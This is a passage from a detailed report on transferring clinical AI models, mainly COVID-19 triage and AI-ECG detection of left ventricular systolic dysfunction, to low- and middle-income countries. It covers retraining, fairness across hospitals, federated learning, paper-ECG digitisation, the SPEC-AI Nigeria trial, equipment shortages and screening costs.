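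Most of the improvement came from having any Vietnamese data. Starting from the British network added 0.043 to the AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City. In Hanoi, the network trained only on local patients did about as well as the British one retrained there, and the difference of 0.012 could easily be chance. Local training may have worked well there because many patients were infected. If the 364 training patients were typical, about 270 had COVID-19, compared with 701 in the whole British training set.

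Retraining in one Vietnamese city also helped in the other, which suggests that the network was learning something the two hospitals shared. Both specialise in infectious diseases and were designated COVID-19 hospitals, and all the patients were in intensive care. The network had to distinguish COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia and other serious infections, which cause similar changes in temperature, breathing and blood, whereas in Britain it had to distinguish COVID-19 from everything that brings people to an emergency department, including injuries.

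The study is weak evidence about moving a model from a rich country to a poorer one. Between 65% and 75% of the Vietnamese patients were infected, compared with 4% to 12% in the British test groups, so the British model might have failed just as badly in an infectious-disease unit in London. The British infections used for training were also from the first half of 2020, while the Vietnamese records run to the end of 2022, by which time vaccines and new variants had changed the typical illness.

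The Vietnamese records also contained some implausible values, such as a haemoglobin of 11 grams per litre, about a tenth of normal. Someone may have entered it in grams per decilitre. Yang and colleagues kept such values because they would also occur in real use. A hospital can check for such errors before paying for retraining, since a wrong unit takes minutes to correct.

The best version, which combined transfer learning with the filled-in variables, reached only 0.727. Transfer learning without the filled-in variables still wrongly flagged about three in five uninfected patients in Ho Chi Minh City. Retraining can change how a model uses the local variables, but it cannot add information they lack.

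### Training on British and Vietnamese patients together

Pooling data, by contrast, lets the largest contributor dominate the training. In *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) trained COVID-19 models on 42,385 patients from the four British hospital groups and the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City. Only 1,092 of the patients (2.6%) were Vietnamese.

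The team measured fairness using equalised odds, treating each hospital as a group. They calculated the model's sensitivity at each of the five hospitals and took the standard deviation, which is zero if all five are equal. They did the same for the false-alarm rate, the share of uninfected people whom the model flags.

1. They trained two ordinary models as a baseline. One was a neural network and the other was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.
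2. They looked for the variables that differed most between Britain and Vietnam, and found breathing rate and temperature. Busy nurses in Ho Chi Minh City may have counted breaths carefully only when a patient looked unwell, and they took temperatures under the arm with non-digital thermometers.
3. They retrained the neural network without one or both of these variables.
4. They put both variables back and tried two training methods designed to reduce bias. In **adversarial debiasing**, a second network tries to work out which hospital a patient came from, and the main network learns to make that difficult. In the **reinforcement learning** method, the model earns points for correct answers and loses them for wrong ones, under a scoring rule that also discourages differences between hospitals.

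| Model | AUROC, all sites | Spread of sensitivity | Spread of false-alarm rate | AUROC, Vietnam | Specificity, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.086 | 0.264 | 0.836 | 15.9% |
| Neural network | 0.866 | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.723 | 17.0% |
| Without breathing rate | 0.839 | 0.052 | 0.196 | 0.694 | 20.5% |
| Without temperature | 0.863 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 21.6% |
| Without either | 0.837 | 0.053 | 0.186 | 0.677 | 21.6% |
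| Adversarial debiasing | 0.852 | 0.074 | 0.227 | 0.757 | 22.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.056 | 0.204 | 0.781 | 23.9% |

Removing breathing rate made results more equal across hospitals, but it was the most useful variable in the data, so accuracy fell both in Vietnam and overall. Temperature was less useful and less reliable, and removing it improved the ranking of Vietnamese patients. Among the neural networks, reinforcement learning gave the best compromise between equality and accuracy. It made results almost as equal across hospitals as removing breathing rate did, and overall AUROC fell by only 0.008.

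Overall specificity fell from 76.1% to 71.6%, which means roughly 1,360 more false alarms among the 30,290 uninfected people in the test set, nearly all of whom were British. In Vietnam, the test set had only about 90 uninfected people, and the method correctly cleared about six more of them. Some of the gain in equality therefore came from making the British results worse.

XGBoost, with no correction for bias, ranked infected Vietnamese patients above uninfected ones more reliably than any other model did (AUROC 0.836). It scored badly on fairness because the team used one cut-off for every hospital, and at that cut-off it flagged 84% of uninfected Vietnamese patients. A separate cut-off for the Vietnamese patients would probably have served them better than any of the debiased networks did. Yang and colleagues say that each site may need its own cut-off, but they did not test one here.

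### ECG models trained on recordings from several countries

Pooling can also go wrong for a technical reason. A **foundation model** learns general patterns from a very large number of records, usually unlabelled, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* describes one that researchers at Imperial College London built from 5.2 million ECGs. The ECGs came from hospitals in Boston, Nashville and Shanghai and from Brazil's telehealth network, with at least 1.1 million from each source.

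The team used **contrastive learning**, which needs no diagnoses. The network turns each ECG into a short list of numbers, *z*. It works on batches of 1,024 ECGs, two from each of 512 patients, and it learns to give the two ECGs from one patient similar lists and everyone else's different ones. For a pair *i* and *j* from the same patient, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(sim(*zᵢ*, *zₖ*)/*τ*) ]

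Here sim measures how similar two lists are, the sum covers every other ECG in the batch, and *τ* controls how much weight the closest matches get. The loss falls when *zᵢ* is more similar to *zⱼ* than to the rest.

If the batch mixes cohorts, the network learns to recognise the recording equipment, because doing so reduces the loss. A Brazilian patient's two ECGs usually share traces of the Brazilian machines, which distinguish them from most of the Boston and Shanghai recordings in the batch. When the researchers plotted the network's output, the ECGs clustered by cohort, and the Brazilian ones split into two groups that matched the two types of recording device, even though the team had filtered out mains hum and converted every recording to the same format.

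The remedy was to fill each batch from a single cohort. The network then can't use traces of a country's equipment to tell patients apart, so it has to find differences between the patients themselves. To compare the two versions, the researchers froze each network and trained a small second network on its output to predict age and sex, using several hundred thousand ECGs from Boston. They tested both versions in Brazil and China without using any labels from those countries.

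| Test patients | Age error, mixed batches | Age error, one cohort per batch | AUROC for sex, mixed batches | AUROC for sex, one cohort per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 24.0 years | 7.9 years | 0.598 | 0.927 |
| China | 14.5 years | 7.2 years | 0.652 | 0.935 |

An average error of 24 years is worse than using no model and simply assuming that everyone in the Brazilian group is of average age. Judging by the spread of ages in that group, that assumption would be wrong by about 15 years on average.

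The version trained on mixed data worked normally on German and British ECGs, although neither country had contributed to its training. It failed on ECGs from Brazil and China, which had supplied more than half of the training recordings. Training a model on a country's data therefore doesn't guarantee that it works there, and a hospital should also ask the developer where the labels came from.

The problem disappeared when the team trained the second network on 10,000 labelled ECGs from each test country. The mixed version then gave the best average results, with an age error of 7.9 years and an AUROC for sex of 0.955. The networks trained only on Boston's or Nashville's hospital patients also did slightly better than those trained only on Brazilian or Shanghai patients, even though the Shanghai collection was the largest. The researchers think sicker patients' ECGs vary more, so the network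 learns more from them. A large collection of mostly normal ECGs may be less useful for training than its size suggests.

Age and sex suited the experiment as stand-ins for disease because every cohort records them in the same way, without a doctor's judgement. Disease labels are scarcer and differ between hospitals. The study did not test whether drawing each training batch from a single cohort would improve detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD) in Brazil.

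### Retraining with a few hundred local ECGs

Most hospitals could not label 10,000 ECGs, but labeling far fewer can help. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Label-efficient cross-population transfer learning for electrocardiographic risk stratification*, trained a small network on 38 measurements from German ECGs, such as heart rate and wave height, and transferred it to a Chinese ECG collection. The average heart rate was 114 beats a minute in the Chinese data, compared with 80 in the German data. They could properly assess four labels: a normal ECG, signs of thickened heart muscle, and two abnormalities of the ST segment and T wave that can indicate poor blood supply.

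The average AUROC for these four was 0.859 in Germany and 0.754 in China. Wang and Lu then froze the network and retrained only its last layer, which is called **linear probing**. The AUROC in China rose to 0.795 with about 160 labelled Chinese ECGs and to 0.829 with about 1,600. Retraining the whole network worked a little better with 1,600 labels but worse with 160, because it adjusts thousands of parameters and a small sample can skew them.

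Recognition of a normal ECG improved most, by 0.135, while recognition of thickened heart muscle hardly changed. The researchers made sure that even the smallest training sample included up to five examples of each abnormality. A hospital starting with unlabelled recordings would have to read many more of them first to do the same. It would need hardly any special equipment, though, since the original network trained in under 30 seconds on an ordinary computer.

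*Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of larger foundation models, found similar results in Brazil. The researchers kept each model frozen and trained simple classifiers on its output, using from under 500 to over 5,000 ECGs. They measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high. For atrial fibrillation on Brazilian ECGs, ECGFounder scored 0.97 with the smallest sample and 0.96 with the largest, while ECG-JEPA rose from 0.67 to 0.77. ECGFounder therefore did far better with a few hundred labels than ECG-JEPA did with thousands, so a hospital has reason to compare several models before paying for more labels.

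Both studies used findings that a cardiologist can see on the ECG, so each label takes only a few minutes of reading. The benchmark also used equal numbers of people with and without each finding, which makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic. LVSD is harder because cardiologists can't see its signs on the ECG, so every label requires a scan. The Tamil Nadu study of old heart attacks is a better guide to the effort LVSD would take, since its team retrained the Swedish model on data from about 2,100 local people, all of whom had an echocardiogram.

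### Whether foundation models are fairer

Because foundation models learn from so many patients, developers hope that they will work more equally across groups. Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, tested this on 187,694 Americans with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack, of whom 20,029 later developed heart failure. They compared three models:

- ECG-FM, a foundation model already trained on about 1.5 million unlabelled ECGs, which they kept frozen
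- the same network without that earlier training
- ResNet1D, an ordinary network about one-thirty-sixth of the size, trained from scratch

They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is the chance that, of two patients, the one who develops heart failure sooner has the higher score. It resembles the AUROC but accounts for when people became ill.

| Model | C-index | Largest gap between racial groups |
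|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM, pretrained | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| ECG-FM, not pretrained | 0.789 | 0.055 |
| ResNet1D | 0.800 | 0.050 |

The pretrained model, ECG-FM, had the smallest accuracy gap between racial groups, but ResNet1D was more accurate for White, Black and Asian patients. A hospital that chose ECG-FM for its fairness would get less accurate predictions for every group. All three models were most accurate for Black patients, whereas the majority group usually gets the best results.

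Patel and colleagues did not check whether the differences between the gaps could be due to chance. Only 3% of the patients were Asian, and about 400 of them developed heart failure, so the results for this group are uncertain. The comparison also disadvantaged the foundation model, ECG-FM, because the team trained all of ResNet1D for the task but left ECG-FM's main network unchanged.

For detecting left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD), the groups in the training data seem to matter less than many people fear. In *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) pretrained a foundation model on 983,200 ECGs from public collections, some of them Brazilian. They then trained it to detect LVSD using only White patients, only non-White patients, or both, with the same number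 of ECGs each time. In Black patients, the AUROC was 0.925 after training on White patients only and 0.908 after training on non-White patients only. In Asian patients, the corresponding figures were 0.907 and 0.900. In women, the AUROC was slightly higher after training only on men (0.882) than after training only on women (0.864).

These results fit the Mayo Clinic's earlier finding that race made little difference to the detection of a low ejection fraction. They do not show that pretraining was responsible, because Hsieh and colleagues did not test a network without pretraining. Several of the researchers work for the company Carelog. All the labelled patients in both studies were treated in the United States, so the results cover differences between groups of Americans but not the differences in machines and care at a hospital in Uganda.

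### Training together without sharing records

Federated learning could give hospitals some of the benefits of pooling while their records stay where they are. A coordinating server sends every hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns the changed weights, and the server averages them and sends out the new version. This repeats for many rounds. In the standard method, each hospital counts in proportion to its number of patients:

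*w* = Σₖ (*nₖ*/*n*) *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* stands for the weights from hospital *k*, *nₖ* for its number of training patients and *n* for the total. Under this formula, the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City would have had a 2.6% share in a joint model with the four British groups. Large hospitals can still dominate the model, even though federated learning protects a small hospital's records.

Shaulian and colleagues say researchers have shown that federated learning is feasible for 12-lead ECGs, but they name several difficulties. Differences in patients, machines and disease frequency can prevent the shared model from settling on a good solution. Hospitals also have to exchange large files repeatedly, and the model updates may reveal information about patients. The review *Federated Learning for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* adds that a shared model often performs poorly because ECGs vary so much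 from person to person, so several teams let each participant keep a partly personalized version.

Some published studies only simulate a network of hospitals. *Introduction and Comparison of Novel Decentral Learning Schemes with Multiple Data Pools* treated four public ECG collections, one of them Chinese, as separate hospitals. Such an experiment can test the mathematics, but not the practical difficulties of keeping a server running in a clinic with power cuts or persuading four hospitals to code their diagnoses in the same way.

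Some collaborations include poorer countries. The European Society of Cardiology describes AI4HF, a heart failure project with clinical sites in Dar es Salaam and Lima as well as three European countries. At each site, six to eight health professionals and a similar number of patients comment on whether the tools suit local practice. This is also a form of adaptation, though it concerns how people use a tool rather than what the model has learned. In HIV research, where teams have mostly worked with small datasets from single sites, *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* mainly found that how well federated learning works depends on differences between sites.

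Federated training might avoid the shortcut that spoiled the Imperial model, because each hospital would form its batches from its own patients. The Imperial researchers did not test this because they had all their recordings in one place.

### How many local labels to collect

The table lists the number of local labels next to the results. The tasks differ, so the rows show the scale of the effort but do not rank the methods.

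| Approach | Local labels used for training | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, German ECG model in China | about 160 | 0.754 → 0.795 |
| The same | about 1,600 | 0.754 → 0.829 |
| Whole network, British COVID-19 model in Ho Chi Minh City | 364, plus 364 for the cut-off | 0.577 → 0.707 |
| New local network in Ho Chi Minh City | 364, plus 364 for the cut-off | 0.664 (no earlier model) |
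| Pooled British and Vietnamese training | 1,092, plus 364 for the cut-off | 0.677 to 0.836, depending on the model |
| One cohort per batch, predicting sex in Brazil | none, but 1.1 million unlabelled ECGs | 0.598 → 0.927 |

A hospital that has finished its silent trial can consider these options in order of the work they require. If the AUROC did not fall, the hospital needs only a new cut-off. If it did fall, the hospital should first look for wrong units, filter settings and misplaced electrodes, then retrain the last layer. Retraining the whole network makes sense with a thousand or more labels, but the developer should make only small adjustments, because the network can otherwise lose what it learned from its original patients. Training from scratch is mainly for hospitals that cannot get a suitable model's weights.

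For LVSD, the number of patients with the condition matters more than the total number of patients. The 364 training patients in Ho Chi Minh City probably included about 90 uninfected patients, who were the smaller group. In a clinic where 5% of patients have LVSD, 364 echocardiograms would find only about 18 cases, and finding 90 would take about 1,800 echocardiograms.

The sampling plan from the silent trial can reduce this. Suppose 2,000 patients have an ECG, 100 of them have LVSD, and the existing model is about as accurate as the Mayo model was at the Mayo Clinic. If the hospital scans everyone the model flags and a random quarter of the rest, it will find about 90 cases with about 760 scans. During retraining, each scanned patient from the unflagged group should count four times, so that the training data still represent the whole clinic. The hospital then has to test the retrained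 model on later patients, and it needs about 139 more people with LVSD to match the first test's precision. If LVSD is equally common among the later patients, the test will need more patients than the retraining did.

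## Equipment, staff, cost and follow-up care

A model that has passed its local test helps a patient only if she can have an ECG, the software can read it, someone can scan her heart and she can get the drugs. For example, a 50-year-old farmer in a rural district might have undiagnosed left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD) and visit her nearest clinic because she tires easily. She could go untreated if any of these steps fails, however accurate the model is.

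### From the clinic door to treatment

A clinic may have no ECG machine. *Status of cardiac arrhythmia services in Africa in 2018* found ECGs in every African country, but mainly in larger hospitals. *The capacity of primary healthcare facilities in Bangladesh* covered 126 facilities and found no equipment for diagnosing heart disease at any level of primary care.

If the clinic sends her to a hospital, she may not get an ECG there either. *Capacity for diagnosis and treatment of heart failure in sub-Saharan Africa* (Carlson, Duber and colleagues, 2017) reports that fewer than half of the surveyed hospitals in Kenya and Uganda had working X-ray, ultrasound and ECG equipment with staff to run it, though this may have improved since.

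A more recent survey suggests that a lack of scanning equipment is now a bigger obstacle than a lack of internet access. For *Facility readiness for decentralized Package of Essential Noncommunicable Disease Interventions-Plus (PEN-Plus) care*, Drown, Adler and colleagues (2025) asked 16 mostly rural hospitals in nine low- and lower-middle-income countries what they had in 2022 and early 2023. Fourteen had internet access and a working computer, and 11 had had uninterrupted electricity for the past week. Only one had a working ultrasound machine with a heart probe. Health ministries had picked these hospitals to become training sites for a new programme, so they may be better equipped than most.

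Staff are also scarce. Nigeria has about one cardiologist for every 475,000 people, and in 2020 up to 18% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had no registered cardiologist, according to *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*. This shortage is partly solvable for ECGs. In Cameroon, rural health workers without specialist training record them on a tablet called the Cardio Pad and send them over the mobile network to cardiologists in the cities. Echocardiograms are harder to delegate because the operator has to find the right views of a moving heart.

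Suppose the farmer gets a scan and it confirms LVSD. *Heart diseases and echocardiography in rural Tanzania* notes that ACE inhibitors and beta-blockers, two common types of heart drug, each reduce deaths and hospital admissions by about a third. In Carlson and colleagues' survey, 51% of Kenyan hospitals and 79% of Ugandan ones had ACE inhibitors. Almost a third of the hospitals in each country had run out of at least one type of heart failure drug in the previous three months. *Assessing the Readiness to Provide Integrated Management of Cardiovascular Diseases* surveyed 258 Kenyan facilities and found that essential medicines were generally missing from the small clinics at the two lowest levels, which made up 88% of the sample. A patient who needs tablets for life may therefore have to travel to a larger hospital for every refill.

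Some diseases go untreated even when they are correctly diagnosed. In the Tanzanian study, 9% of adults needed drugs to prevent blood clots. The hospital could not do the blood test that makes the older drug, warfarin, safe to use, and most patients could not afford the newer ones, so people with atrial fibrillation went without treatment to prevent clots. A model that finds hidden atrial fibrillation would do little for them. Heart procedures are even scarcer. *The need for equity in interventional cardiology care in sub-Saharan Africa* reports one working laboratory for opening blocked arteries in Uganda, a country of 48 million people.

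These losses multiply. Suppose that half of 100 people with LVSD reach a hospital with a working ECG, half of those the model flags get a scan, and half of those with a confirmed diagnosis find the drugs in stock. If the model has the 95.6% sensitivity that the South Korean model had in Kenya, about 12 of the 100 would get treatment. A perfect model would add only about one more person for every 200 with the disease, so a health ministry in this position would gain far more from scanners or drugs than from a better model. The halves are only illustrative, and a hospital that has an ECG machine is more likely than others to have a scanner too.

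### Models that read pictures of paper ECGs

Many hospitals that do record ECGs print them and keep no digital file. Software can digitise a photograph of the printout, converting it back into a signal that an ordinary AI-ECG model can read. Alternatively, developers can train a model to read the photograph directly.

*Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* describes a model of the second kind, trained on Brazil's CODE collection of 2,228,236 ECGs from 811 of the 853 municipalities in the state of Minas Gerais. CODE contains digital signals, so the researchers had to make the pictures themselves:

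1. They converted every recording to 300 measurements a second and cut out five seconds. They discarded about 4% of recordings because software could find no heartbeat in them.
2. A program drew each recording as a printed ECG in one of four layouts. Two of these swapped the positions of the chest and limb leads, so that the model had to read the lead labels instead of memorising where each lead usually sits.
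3. They made a second set of pictures with different starting points and background colours.
4. During training, the computer tilted each picture by up to 10 degrees either way, as a careless photographer might.

The model is designed to detect six disorders of rhythm or electrical conduction. Its average AUROC was 0.99 on Brazilian ECGs held back from training. On the German PTB-XL collection, it was 0.97 according to the paper's abstract and 0.98 according to its results. The model did slightly better than one the team trained on the signals themselves, which is odd because the pictures contain no information that the signals lack. The researchers have no firm explanation, but the two models' different designs may account for it.

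The model was weaker on first-degree AV block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, than its averages suggest. In Brazil, its AUROC for this disorder was 0.98, but it found only 61% of cases and half of its alarms were wrong. Only about 1.5% of the Brazilian ECGs had the disorder, which helps to explain the false alarms. In Germany, the model found 57% of cases.

Some of those errors were in the labels. Two cardiologists re-read 120 supposed false alarms from Brazil and Germany and judged that the model was right every time. However, the team had picked the alarms the model was most confident about, so this is weak evidence about the less certain ones. On 827 Brazilian ECGs that several cardiologists had checked carefully, the model's sensitivity for first-degree AV block was 96%, and 71% of its alarms were correct.

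A more basic reason for caution at a hospital with paper records is that the Brazilian and German tests used clean, computer-drawn images. The team had only 106 real images, 64 from a rural hospital in Missouri (average AUROC 0.98) and 42 from the internet (0.93). The model also does not screen for LVSD, whereas the Yale image model tested on Brazilian civil servants and the smartphone model tested in Chagas patients do.

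### The 2024 competition to digitise paper ECGs

The PhysioNet Challenge for 2024 tested both approaches on real paper. According to Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues (2024) in *Digitization and Classification of ECG Images*, the organisers gave teams 21,799 German ECGs and a program that draws them with artificial creases, shadows and handwriting. For the hidden test, they printed 1,977 other ECGs and scanned or photographed them to make 35,595 images of clean, stained and deteriorated paper. PhysioNet's *Results for the 2024 Challenge* adds that the test included photographs of ECGs on a computer screen.

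The score for digitisation was the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ [ Σ*xᵢ*² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*)² ]

Here *x* is the true signal and *y* is the signal the software recovered. At 10 decibels the error has a tenth of the signal's power, and at 0 decibels it has as much power as the signal. For classification, in which software had to name the abnormalities, the score was the average F1 across 11 labels.

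| Task and team | Scans only | All types of image |
|---|---|---|
| Digitisation, SignalSavants (1st) | 12.15 | 0.57 |
| Digitisation, BAPORlab (2nd) | 5.49 | 1.47 |
| Classification, AIMED (1st) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Classification, Intentec AIC (2nd) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Classification, BAPORlab (3rd) | 0.73 | 0.66 |

On scans, the winning digitiser's average score corresponds to an error with about 6% of the signal's power. This rises to 88% when photographs and damaged paper are included. Since that average still includes the scans, the other images alone must have scored even worse. A clinic that owns a flatbed scanner should therefore use it instead of a phone.

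Classification results were much better. Some teams whose recovered signals contained more noise than signal still named the abnormalities nearly as well as the leaders. The organisers think this is mostly because the digitisation score penalises small errors in the tallest waves, which seldom matter to a doctor. A low score is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a digitiser is useless for diagnosis. A commercial product, PMcardio, outperformed all the entries, though its results also varied with the type of image.

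Later work has tried to close the gap. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (2025) concludes that no competition entry was robust on photographs and offers a free tool. The tool straightens the picture, separates the trace from the background, identifies the layout and measures the grid before rebuilding the signal. Qasmi and Ali, two researchers in Pakistan, warn that a single average can hide total failure on one kind of damage, and they score digitisers separately on nine types. A hospital whose printouts have mostly faded needs the result for faded paper. None of the competition's 11 labels was LVSD, whose signs are subtler than those of a fast heartbeat and may be easier to lose in a poor photograph.

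### The SPEC-AI Nigeria trial

Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country, has the world's highest reported rate of peripartum cardiomyopathy, at about one in 96 deliveries. Doctors often miss it because late pregnancy also causes breathlessness and swollen legs. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether AI would help doctors detect the condition.

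Between August 2022 and September 2023, researchers at six teaching hospitals enrolled 1,232 women aged 18 to 49 who were pregnant or had given birth in the past year. A computer assigned half to usual care and half to AI screening, and 1,195 completed the first visit. The usual-care group also had a 12-lead ECG, but the AI used it only to estimate their age and sex. This gave both groups the benefit of an ECG and some attention.

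Women in the screening group had two AI tests. One used the 12-lead ECG, and its results usually came back within a week. The other used a digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG for 15 seconds. A nurse or doctor placed it at two points on the chest, the woman then held it in her hands, and an app gave the result immediately. Every woman in this group also had an echocardiogram at the start. To keep these extra scans from inflating the number of cases found, the researchers counted a case only if the AI had flagged it too. They defined LVSD broadly, as an ejection fraction below 50%.

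| Test | Cases found by the end | Odds ratio against usual care (95% confidence interval) | Flagged at entry | With LVSD among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital stethoscope | 24 of 587 (4.1%) | 2.12 (1.05–4.27) | 122 | 22 |
| 12-lead ECG, FDA-cleared model | 20 of 587 (3.4%) | 1.75 (0.85–3.62) | 30 | 14 |
| 12-lead ECG, original Mayo model | 18 of 587 (3.1%) | 1.57 (0.75–3.29) | 19 | 10 |
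| Usual care | 12 of 608 (2.0%) | – | – | – |

Screening with the stethoscope doubled the number of diagnoses, which works out at one extra case for every 47 women screened. The 12-lead models also found more cases than usual care did, but chance could explain those differences. (The paper's main results credit each 12-lead model with four more cases at entry than its accuracy table does, perhaps because they cover different recordings.)

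The trial does not show that the stethoscope is better than the 12-lead ECG. The same women had both tests, and the stethoscope found only four more cases than the better 12-lead model. One positive stethoscope recording out of three was enough to flag a woman, which raised sensitivity to 22 of 23 cases but caused 100 false alarms, compared with 16 for the FDA-cleared model. Using only the recording from the angled chest position would have found 20 cases with 45 false alarms, which may suit a hospital with few scanners better.

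The original Mayo model had an AUROC of 0.92 for an ejection fraction of 35% or less, the definition it was trained on, but at its cut-off it found only seven of the 17 women with the condition. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, a later study of 1,820 women in the United States, Nigeria, Israel and Pakistan, also found that a refined model ranked patients well in every region but that its sensitivity varied between sites.

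Women in usual care had an echocardiogram only if their doctor ordered one, and some may have had to pay for it. If LVSD was as common in that group as in the AI group, about 24 of them had it at the start, and doctors found 11 of those cases. The trial therefore compared AI plus a guaranteed scan with usual care, in which a scan was not guaranteed. It is good evidence for that combination, but a hospital that buys the stethoscope and cannot guarantee the scan should expect a smaller gain.

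Twelve women died in the screening group and three in the usual-care group, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = .026). Five of the deaths in the screening group and all three in the usual-care group had cardiovascular causes, and most of the rest were from kidney failure, infection or unknown causes. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that they heard about more deaths in the screening group because those women's families knew the staff better. Nigeria has no national register of deaths, and the team learned of nine of the 15 by phone. This explanation is plausible, because it is hard to see how a 15-second recording could lead to kidney failure, but nobody can confirm it. The trial left treatment to each woman's doctor and offers no evidence that screening saved lives.

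### What the trial team had to work around

All six hospitals had at least two cardiologists and a scanner, so the trial took place in some of the best conditions in Nigeria. Even so, Adedinsewo, Onietan and colleagues (2025) describe many difficulties in *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments*.

The first problem arose before the trial began, because the stethoscope and the portable ECG need mobile apps that neither Apple's nor Google's app store offered in Nigeria. The team bought tablets in the United States and loaded the apps there. The companies released the apps in Nigeria before the trial ended. Mayo Clinic's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled digital stethoscope can help diagnose peripartum cardiomyopathy* reports that the tool has FDA approval and is on sale in the US, but this evidently did not guarantee that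 a Nigerian hospital could use it.

The 12-lead machines also came from the United States, because Nigerian suppliers had none in stock that could export digital files. Two of them broke down, probably because of power surges, and the manufacturer's local office could not repair or replace them. Early recordings showed electrical interference, especially when a machine was plugged in or stood near an ultrasound scanner. Running the machines on battery power or moving them to another room helped, but changing settings did not.

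Power cuts often forced staff to postpone echocardiograms, and some women did not come back. Only one hospital employed sonographers, the technicians who perform ultrasound scans. At the others, cardiologists and junior doctors did the scans in addition to each seeing 20 to 40 clinic patients a day. Five of the six hospitals still used paper records, so finding out what had happened to a patient took time. Basic broadband reached only 31% of Nigerians in 2018, and the sites bought mobile Wi-Fi devices to keep the study software running.

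Other obstacles involved staff and patients rather than equipment. At the northern hospitals, women needed a female staff member to record the ECG, and some sites had to hire and train one. Some women who felt well did not believe the diagnosis or expected a miraculous cure, and many left decisions about care to their husbands. However, every site reported that most patients and staff were willing to use AI, and in Lagos every eligible woman agreed to take part.

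The team's main proposal is to pair the battery-powered stethoscope with a handheld ultrasound device that uses AI to guide an untrained operator. This would directly address the shortage of sonographers, but the hospital would have to test two AI tools instead of one. The team also recommends buying locally available ECG machines, once someone has checked that the model works on their recordings.

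### What screening costs

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used data from the American EAGLE trial and assumed that the ECG and the AI reading cost $50 each. Screening added $386 to the cost of each patient's care and cost $27,858 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health), according to Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered ECG screening a cost-effective way to ID heart failure patients*. American health economists usually count that as good value, but the estimate is of little use to a hospital in Uganda, where prices, wages and the chance of getting treatment are different.

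Nobody appears to have published a cost-effectiveness study of 12-lead AI-ECG for LVSD in any LMIC. The closest study is Wang and colleagues' work on past heart attacks in Tamil Nadu, which used a single-lead device. They estimate that screening the 2.5% of people whom their model ranked highest would cost $1,999 per life-year saved. That is cheap even for rural India, but the top group had so few cases that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

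A hospital can do a simple calculation of its own. Let *a* be the cost per patient of the ECG and the AI reading, *e* the cost of an echocardiogram, and *f* the share of patients the model flags. Screening with AI first costs less than scanning everyone if

*a* + *f* × *e* < *e*, or *a* < (1 − *f*) × *e*

If the model flags 31% of patients, as it did among the Kenyans who had a scan, it saves money over scanning everyone only when the ECG and AI reading together cost less than 69% of the price of a scan. If they cost $100, as the American study assumed, AI would save money only where a scan cost more than about $145. If a local scan costs $40, the ECG and AI reading must cost less than about $28. The hospital should therefore ask the seller for a price per reading before it starts a silent trial. Where the clinic records ECGs anyway, only the AI fee counts. This calculation leaves out the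 cases the model misses, and it assumes the hospital could scan everyone, which it cannot do with one sonographer.

False alarms are part of this cost. At $40 a scan, false alarms in the Nigerian trial would have cost $4,000 with the stethoscope and $640 with the FDA-cleared 12-lead model. Upkeep adds the cost of electrodes, batteries, voltage stabilisers, mobile data, repairs, and the staff time to test each new version of the software. A donated machine saves only the purchase price. Shaulian and colleagues expect the cost of running the algorithm to matter less than whether it directs scans to the right people and improves their health.

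Most Nigerians pay for their own health care. In Cameroon, a day-long ECG recording or an exercise test cost about $180 in 2018, roughly 2.7 times the monthly minimum wage. If a scan cost anything like that, the farmer with LVSD could get a free AI reading but could not afford the scan she was referred for. A programme that covered the scan and the first months of tablets would reach fewer people for the same money, but more of those it flagged would get treatment.

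## Deciding whether to use an imperfect model, and who is responsible

Few hospitals will find a model that is as accurate for their own patients as it was for the patients whose data it was trained on. If the results of a local test are disappointing, a hospital can use the model anyway, wait for a better one, or spend the money on something else. Regulators leave much of that decision to the hospital, and people who work on health in poorer countries disagree about what it should do.

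### The case for using a weaker model now

The argument for using an imperfect model starts from the shortage of doctors. Africa has about 2.6 doctors for every 10,000 people, according to TechCabal's *AI will reshape African healthcare. Who controls it matters*. In *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, Vota (2025) writes that the real choice in many LMICs is between care with AI and no care at all, and he expects that these countries will never train enough doctors. He concludes that there is a duty to use AI where it clearly does better than the available alternatives. He wants regulators to fast-track tools that have already worked in similar places.

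Vota writes about generative AI, and much of his evidence compares it with doctors. For a clinic with no doctor, the relevant comparison is between a nurse with the tool and a nurse without it.

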